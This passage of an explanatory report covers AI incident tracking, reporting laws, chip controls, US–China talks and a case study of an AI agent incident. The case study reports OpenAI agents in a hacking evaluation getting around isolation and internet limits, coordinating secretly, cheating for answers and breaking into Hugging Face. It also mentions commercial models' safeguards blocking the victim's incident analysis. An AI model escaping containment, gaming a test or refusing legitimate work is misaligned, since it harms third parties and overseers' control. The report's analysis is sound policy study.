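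kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. Knowing the phase in the news-based database would therefore barely help someone predict the phase in the official records.

Some disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no driverless-car incidents in 46 of the 85 months, a phase the official series was never in. But the two sources agreed in only 13 of the other 39 months, a kappa of about 0.15, which is still very low. McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper that reports this unflattering result.

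The paper also reports incidents per million miles driven. The raw count was flat, while this rate appeared to decline, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues then asked whether an expert could do better with the same database by reading the reports instead of analyzing them statistically. They excluded Teslas, which a human driver supervised, and small trials outside California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so risk would depend mainly on miles driven. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise around June 2022, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. According to the paper, the last two roughly mark the start and end of the riskiest period in the official data.

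This is plausible, and a good public-health officer works this way, but it is a weak test. The readers were the paper's own authors, not an independent panel, and they had the official data, which could have influenced them. Because of their assumption about safety, they also found only changes in how many cars were on the road, as they acknowledge, and could not have found a change in how dangerous each car was.

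### Deepfakes, where nobody keeps official records

The second case was deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. The database had 296 such incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No agency counts deepfakes or the people who make them, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like with a star.

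After adjusting for this and for public interest in deepfakes, they found a sudden break in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The adjusted level then stayed high for 43 months. The break remained after many changes to their settings. They link it to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but this explanation is doubtful because both programs came out only in 2023. GitHub stars are also a poor measure of how many fraudsters use a program.

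The final label also required some judgement. The paper labelled deepfakes "unmitigated", although its six-phase rules classed them as endemic and mitigated. The reason given was that no policy had been shown to reduce deepfakes overall. That is probably fair, but it means a government could assign a different phase to the same data and so arrive at a different set of measures.

The paper's more useful conclusion is that rules work when they reach a platform that can enforce them. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its driverless tests at once. A regulator can contact the few companies that have fleets and permits, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people have already copied. The paper's measure of deepfake risk fell sharply after a TikTok policy of August 2020, but not after later government declarations and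 laws. The conclusion is sensible, but the TikTok result is shaky because the database contained hardly any deepfake incidents in 2020.

### Who has to report, and to whom

Mandatory reports could replace news stories as the main source of incident data. The European Union and California now have laws requiring them, but these laws cover only a small part of the harm.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force |
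|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market-surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Since 2 August 2026, but with little effect yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
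| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the company may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the language of public health, describing the duty as an early warning system for spotting harmful patterns.

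Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents, will provide little warning for now. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU did not postpone Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that it binds anyone yet. Once it does, the AI Office will receive the reports when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

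California's law covers fewer kinds of harm. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the reportable events as unauthorised tampering, loss of control, deliberate evasion of safeguards and a catastrophic risk that materialises. An analysis by the California State Assembly sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not count. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, although the emergency office must produce an annual report (Mayer Brown (2025)).

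SB 53 is closer to a security law than a public-health one. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, its report form requires a date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require the number of users, so even with full compliance California could count incidents but not calculate a rate.

### Why companies avoid keeping count

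AI companies know far more than newspapers about how their systems fail. McGregor thinks they keep quiet mainly because a record of harm is also evidence for a lawsuit. An engineer who writes an honest account of how a chatbot failed a suicidal user may later have to give it to the family's lawyers. Many companies therefore collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labeled as records of harm.

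The product frame and the health frame conflict here. Lawsuits punish a company for knowing about a danger and failing to act, which encourages it to address the dangers it knows about but also to avoid learning about others. This second effect seems to have limits, since OpenAI published its figure for suicidal conversations in October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued. Lawsuits can also reveal information, though usually many years late, as when the opioid cases forced companies to release internal documents.

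American aviation faced a similar problem. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because NASA cannot punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate law keeps the official accident investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

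AI companies could not simply copy aviation's reporting system, which mainly protects individual pilots from a regulator. Airlines still have to compensate victims, whereas AI companies fear the victims' lawyers. A rule that kept every incident record out of court would have deprived the families suing over chatbots of some of their best evidence. American hospitals have a compromise that might suit AI better. Since 2005, federal law has protected reports that hospitals send to approved safety organisations, but patients who sue can still obtain their ordinary medical records.

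McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This might make products safer, but outside researchers would still have only the news to work from. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because officials already know how to share data on software flaws and companies object less. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, introduced in June 2026, would set up a voluntary national programme covering both security and safety flaws. Starting with security may be the practical choice, but the best data would again be on harms that involve an attacker.

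### Harm reduction for AI

A 2024 article from JMIR, a group of digital-health journals, was an early proposal to apply public-health ethics to AI, along with harm reduction such as Portugal's use of clean needles and methadone. Public-health ethicists consider whether a measure does enough good for the population to justify its burden on individuals, whether a less restrictive one would work as well, and who bears that burden.

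Some safeguards that followed the chatbot lawsuits, such as Character.AI's crisis-line pop-up and hourly reminder, are already harm reduction in this sense. A ban might protect a few vulnerable users better, but it would take the chatbot away from everyone else, and some vulnerable users would switch to a product with fewer safeguards.

This approach needs measurement more than a ban does. A company could give the hourly reminder to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how many in each half later show signs of crisis. Without such a test, no one can tell a reminder that works from one that everyone clicks away. Mengesha and colleagues read OpenAI's scores as implying that bad responses to suicidal users fell from about 60% to 8% during 2025. If that is roughly right, changing the model did far more than most warnings could, but only someone outside the company could confirm the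 drop.

### The disaster that happens only once

Epidemiologists learn from repeated cases. A thousand cases of food poisoning can lead them to one factory and help them prevent more. If an advanced AI system caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a war, there might be no second case to learn from. Before the catastrophe, an incident database would look reassuring because it contained no such event.

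The usual reply is to count near misses. Abraham and colleagues suggest that less severe incidents may precede serious ones, and they recommend legal protection for companies that disclose them. Suppose a company runs 10,000 dangerous tasks a year behind three independent safeguards, each of which fails on one task in 100. All three will fail on the same task about once a century, which is too rare to study, but exactly two will fail about three times a year and exactly one about 294 times. An investigator with those records could estimate the risk of all three failing, and find the weakest safeguard, decades before it happened.

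Existing rules only partly support this. Article 73 covers harm that has already happened. California's law is better here because it can require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt.

The arithmetic also depends on the safeguards failing independently. If a model could recognise and avoid all three at once, the company might see no near misses even though every safeguard had failed. Each new model also partly resets the count. Aircraft of the same type fly for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months, so investigators may still be studying one model's near misses when the public is already using the next.

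## Chip controls and US–China talks: AI as an arms-control problem

An incident database is little use to the arms-control negotiator in the hospital example, because it records past harm and the negotiator has to know what a rival could build next year. Arms-control treaties limit things that each side can count, such as missile launchers, warheads or kilograms of uranium. Anyone who treats AI as an arms-control problem therefore needs something countable that every dangerous AI project has to use.

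### Why negotiators settle on chips

An AI developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms (training methods) and compute. People can email an algorithm or copy a data set onto a disk, and researchers take their knowledge with them wherever they go. Chips are easier to track. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Only a few companies can make them, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips.

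Several proposals therefore treat chips much as nuclear treaties treat uranium, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025). Hatz also reports two limits of the comparison. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. And a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied. Anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run it on far fewer chips than the training took.

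Chips also differ from morphine, which the drug treaties track by comparing exporters' and importers' accounts. Patients use morphine up, and its medical purpose is fairly clear. A chip works for years, and its owner can use it to train a dangerous model one month and forecast the weather the next. A treaty body with good accounts could therefore know who holds the chips, but not what the owners do with them.

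### The arithmetic of a training run

Proposals usually measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The number of chips needed is

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds).

Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. Completing a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days therefore takes about 32,000 chips.

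The table repeats the calculation for two smaller runs. The costs are based on a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The last column uses an assumed power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

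| Operations in the run | Chips for 90 days | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $1 billion | 45 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | $10 million | 450 kilowatts |
| 10^22 | 3 | $100,000 | 4.5 kilowatts |

A government would struggle to hide a 45-megawatt data centre, which needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, but 320 chips would fit in the basement of an office block. A treaty that limits training runs to 10^26 operations is therefore much easier to police than one that limits them to 10^24.

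### How better algorithms and scattered sites weaken the limit

A limit that is easy to police soon becomes too loose. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year. After four years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24. A developer could train it in 90 days on 400 chips, far below the limit meant to prevent it.

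Scher and colleagues expect a limit on training compute to start weakening before a treaty takes effect. Better algorithms and data are quickly increasing what a model can do with a given amount of compute, so by then a model trained at the limit could be much more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute in 2025.

A limit on training also misses some of the compute that makes a model capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, so some of their ability comes from the compute used to run them.

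Developers could also divide a training run among many sites. In principle, 2,000 sites with 16 chips each could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 20 such sites could complete a run of 10^24 in the same time. This is difficult because chips must keep exchanging results during training, and links between cities are far slower than cables inside a building. Researchers have found ways to exchange results less often, though these make training somewhat less efficient. Coordinating 2,000 secret sites still sounds very hard, though coordinating 20 does not.

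Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit every year or two. Each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection and would require the rival's agreement.

### Export controls, registries, inspections and proof of use

Export controls are the only proposed tool that governments already use on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing chips.

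A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would report every sale. Manufacturers and licensing officials hold parts of this information, but no international registry exists. The hardest part would be finding the chips companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records with mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblower tips.

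Location checks are at the prototype stage. They work because a signal in a fibre-optic cable travels only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a coded question to a chip, and the answer comes back in 4 milliseconds. The signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 400 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Beijing. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the secret code from the chip and puts it in another machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and that customers could choose whether to install it.

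A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in Beijing might be renting the chip near Singapore over the internet, a gap the Commerce Department tried to close in November.

Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and compare them with the registry. International inspectors already do this for nuclear material and certain chemicals, but for AI it has only been proposed. Companies would worry that inspectors might steal a model's weights or learn how it was trained, and governments would worry about military secrets.

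The most useful tool would prove what a chip had done, but it is also the least developed. Inspectors would at least want to know whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, ask the owner for training records that account for the snapshots, and rerun a small part of the training to check the records.

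Random checks can detect cheating even when inspectors examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and secretly uses 500 of them, or 5%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 60 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 500 is about 0.95^60, or 5%. But this works only for chips that the inspectors know about, so proving how chips are used depends on a good registry.

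| Tool | What it reveals | Whose consent it needs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Licensed sales | None from the rival | In force |
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips | The rival's, to be complete | On paper, apart from sellers' and licensing records |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's owner, while it is optional | Prototype software |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips are there, and of what type | The rival's | On paper for AI |
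| Proof of use | Whether the chips trained a new model | The rival's | On paper, with small experiments |

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues combined most of these tools in their draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. Its researchers expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

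The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed used above, 16 chips could pass 10^22 operations in 18 days, so a small group could evade the approval rule fairly easily. Breaking the outright ban at 10^24 operations would take the group almost five years unless it had more chips.

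At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Meanwhile, the member states would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that could distinguish permitted from forbidden work. Members would use sanctions and export controls against countries that refused to join, and could disrupt a dangerous project if nothing else worked.

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on compute would soon stop working if algorithms kept improving. These restrictions are its weakest part. Officials can count chips in a warehouse, but a better training method is hard to detect, since it may be twenty lines of code that someone works out at home. The draft relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations, and a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk.

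Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets. They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They think that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If they are right, a long halt would require China's agreement, however unlikely that looks.

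### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a scheme that needs less cooperation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it. Under the scheme, a country that saw a rival approaching a decisive lead in AI could sabotage the rival's project, for example with a cyberattack on its data centres. Knowing this, neither side would race ahead. The rest of the strategy covers American competitiveness and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

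A rival that threatens sabotage has to be able to act before the project succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. Suppose a training project takes ten months. The rival discovers it after seven and needs two more to prepare the sabotage, leaving a month to spare. If better methods shorten the project to eight months and the rival still discovers it after seven, the sabotage will come too late.

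*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) analyses a similar situation called "Threat of Sabotage", which is stable only if countries can see and damage each other's AI projects. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to breach. Barnett and Scher think countries can probably see and damage rival projects while frontier training needs many thousands of chips. Training on scattered sites would make this harder, and would undermine a treaty for the same reason.

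They rate the risk of war in this situation as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. Their concern about war is reasonable, even though one would expect two MIRI employees who favour a negotiated halt to be hard on the alternatives. A leader who orders an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centre cannot be sure that the other side will respond only with cyberattacks. They also ask whether such a stand-off could lead to an agreement with verification, as Cold War deterrence eventually did.

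### What nuclear history can teach

The draft treaty and the deterrence scheme both borrow from nuclear history, as does much other writing on AI governance. Hatz searched for works that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain to derive lessons for AI, and reviewed 43. She sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early years of a powerful technology, from the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control;
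- international security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the favourite model;
- domestic safety regulation, based largely on nuclear power stations.

Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. A country can give up warheads and still run its hospitals and banks as before, but it cannot be sure of that if it gives up advanced chips. Critics also point out that software is hard to monitor, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima. Even the scholars Hatz reviewed mostly reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though many apply it to military uses of AI.

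Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, as mutual assured destruction did for Hendrycks and his co-authors. It can make bold ideas respectable, since governments did once discuss handing atomic energy to an international body. It can also show people what to avoid, and then the differences between the cases are instructive too. In 1946, for example, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one study in the review, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China would probably see an AI treaty that froze the American lead in much the same way.

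Hatz's reply is persuasive to scholars, who can take an idea from history and test it. It is less persuasive to someone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" on the grounds that the IAEA exists, because that argument depends on AI and nuclear technology being alike in the ways that matter for inspection. Hatz also selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, so her sample largely leaves out people who think the comparison is a waste of time.

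The fourth area on her list doesn't fit well with the idea that an analogy determines the tool. Writers who begin with nuclear weapons tend to propose treaties and controls on materials, while those who begin with nuclear power stations tend to propose safety regulators, insurance, liability law and incident reports, which are mostly the tools of the product and public-health frames.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel

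The talks governments have held are much more modest than any of these schemes. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed on new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would also be useful as intelligence.

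On 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers only to AI. The two governments' announcements were otherwise nearly identical.

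Neither side has said what counts as an incident. Bessent, who led the preparations, said in a speech on 10 November that each country should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The American test for such models is classified, so it is unclear how much the two sides could compare.

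A second EconoTimes article, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), reported on 17 November that the next exchange was still to come. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. According to AsiaOne, he added in the same sentence that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The second promise is narrower because it covers only major actions. A drone that selects and destroys one truck without human approval would break the first promise but probably not the second, since few commanders would call that a major action.

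In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had reached a more precise understanding when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of decision, and neither side has explained how it will work. It would also be very hard to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether an officer weighed each strike carefully or clicked "approve" on a list of forty.

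### Confidence-building measures

The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September deal is a set of confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other, so that an accident or a misreading is less likely to lead to war. The deal is not arms control, she argues, because it does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

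The Cold War had both kinds of arrangement. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, did not remove any missiles. In May 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other, which limited behaviour but not the number of ships. The same month they signed an arms-control agreement that froze the number of certain missile launchers, and each side could count the other's launchers from satellites.

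Lonergan's distinction gives a fairer standard for the 2026 talks. By that standard, the incident channel works if officials use it in a crisis and believe what they hear, even if China keeps buying chips. If AI agents running on Chinese servers attacked an American power company, Beijing could use the channel to say that criminals were responsible. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the message would help only if Beijing could offer some evidence or had been honest in earlier cases.

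She wrote before the Shenzhen meeting. That meeting's statement on military decisions is slightly closer to arms control because it is supposed to restrain what armed forces do. But it is only a statement of intent, since there is no agreed text and no way to check it.

### Rivalry and agreement

Export controls and verification both deal with chips, but they serve different purposes. The United States imposes export controls alone to keep its lead over China, and they work best when China cannot get around them. Verification supports an agreement in which both countries accept limits on themselves and let each other check compliance.

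Different departments also run the chip controls and the talks. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that when a reporter asked Bessent in May 2026 about approvals for H200 sales, he said they were a matter for the Commerce Department, not the Treasury. The Treasury has led the talks. This fits the idea that each frame comes with its own agency, although an economic ministry is an unexpected choice for an arms-control problem. The division is not complete, since Bessent had also voiced views on chip restrictions that differed from the commerce secretary's.

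Bessent sees the talks as a product of American strength. He told the same interviewer that he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a similar attempt by the United States to set the rules from a position of strength.

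Chip controls can help an agreement by keeping advanced chips scarce in countries that have not joined, which is why Scher and colleagues include them in their treaty. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

But chip controls may also make chips harder to count. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply of chips, though he thought it was many years behind. A registry is fairly simple to keep while most advanced chips come from a few companies regulated by the US or its allies. If China builds its own factories, other governments will be able to count their output only through China's declarations and the inspections it allows.

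Location checks have a similar problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing American legislators' calls for tracking features. Software that could reassure both sides under a treaty looks like spying when one side installs it in the other's computers. Chinese officials would be more likely to trust a check that their own engineers helped design and could take apart. But that work would teach those engineers more about the chips that American export controls are meant to keep from them.

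## One AI agent incident seen through four frames

Two months before the United States and China announced their incident channel, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another American company, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Legislators, state attorneys general and foreign-policy analysts all responded, so it is easier than usual to compare what people ask under each frame.

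### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To find the upper limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI ran them without safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and shared what they found on an improvised message board. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

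| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service; security staff start repairs without grasping the wider problem |
| 8 July | Agents taking the hacking test set up a new message board |
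| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who did it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their part in the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models. The only customer-facing data affected was five datasets of test solutions, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the agents also reached systems at another company, Modal Labs, and OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts the agents had entered on four outside services.

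OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

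Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, whereas early accounts described a single agent stealing an answer key. Most of the agents had already obtained their answers by cheating, according to OpenAI, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

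The table lists what people asked for under each frame. Where there is little or no documented response, it lists what we would expect people using that frame to ask for.

| Frame | Question | Evidence sought | Tool | Documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security threat | How did the agents get out, and why did nobody notice? | Logs, a timeline, briefings | Federal power to halt models; security audits | Yes |
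| Defective product | Did OpenAI endanger or mislead the public? | Internal documents | Court orders and penalties | Yes |
| Public-health problem | How often does this happen, and what makes it rarer? | Rates, near misses, causes | Root-cause investigations | Only the tool, as a proposal |
| Weapon under treaty | Could a rival state mistake this for an attack? | Proof of who ran the agents | Warnings between governments | No, only predicted |

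### Security: a switch that nobody would have known to use

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, DW reported. It would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties also proposed that auditors accredited by the Commerce Department conduct independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, according to a news report published by Lieu's office. The White House was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

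Other legislators wanted information first. Representative Casar's office (2026) warned in a letter of serious implications for national security and asked OpenAI to publish its logs. OpenAI responded by pointing to reports that it and the outside researchers had already published, according to the office's follow-up letter. Two members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked for a briefing on how the models got past the safeguards and why nobody noticed sooner, in a request published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 more questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

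A kill switch would probably not have helped in July, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but didn't know what they were doing. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, said that organisations should be able to spot an AI operating inside their networks as well as shut it down quickly. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

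The response from cyber agencies is harder to trace. In a routine update, CISA added two software flaws to its list of those attackers are known to exploit. Forkast read a lot into this update by calling it a fundamental shift in federal policy. Corporate security chiefs responded more directly, issuing emergency guidance through the Cloud Security Alliance.

The incident also shows a difficulty with thinking only about hostile users. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

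The security proposals also barely addressed models that stay inside a company. Executive Order 14409 ties the timing of the government's early access to a model's release to trusted partners, and this model had no release date. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers such models.

### Liability: fifteen attorneys general and a demand to stop testing

On 3 August fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told the company to preserve eleven kinds of material, including records of earlier break-ins, staff complaints about safeguards, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena.

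Six of the fifteen were among the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October. Those suits are mostly about what ChatGPT does to its users, and they use the incident as supporting evidence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions as evidence that its agents may commit computer crimes or act deceptively against a user's wishes. This supports the wider claim that OpenAI's promises of safety were false.

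Iowa went further and added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. This count targets what a company does in its own laboratory, before it has sold anything. It could cover dangers that an ordinary product claim would miss, but it may be difficult to win because consumer law mainly protects people who buy things, and nobody had bought this model.

California's suit of 16 November centres on the incident. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has tested the state's allegation that agents escaped containment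 more than 80 times, which Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Johnson & Johnson escaped a nuisance verdict in Oklahoma partly because it no longer controlled the pills it had sold. OpenAI can't easily make that argument, since it was running the agents itself. The Oklahoma court also objected that a nuisance must interfere with a right the whole public shares. That objection may help OpenAI more, because the main victim was one company. OpenAI publicly replied that California had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If so, that is a reason to examine the other laboratories too, and a suit against one defendant will not do that.

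The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all tests of this kind until it could show it had them under control. A long halt would make another escape less likely, but security evaluators would learn less about what the next model can do.

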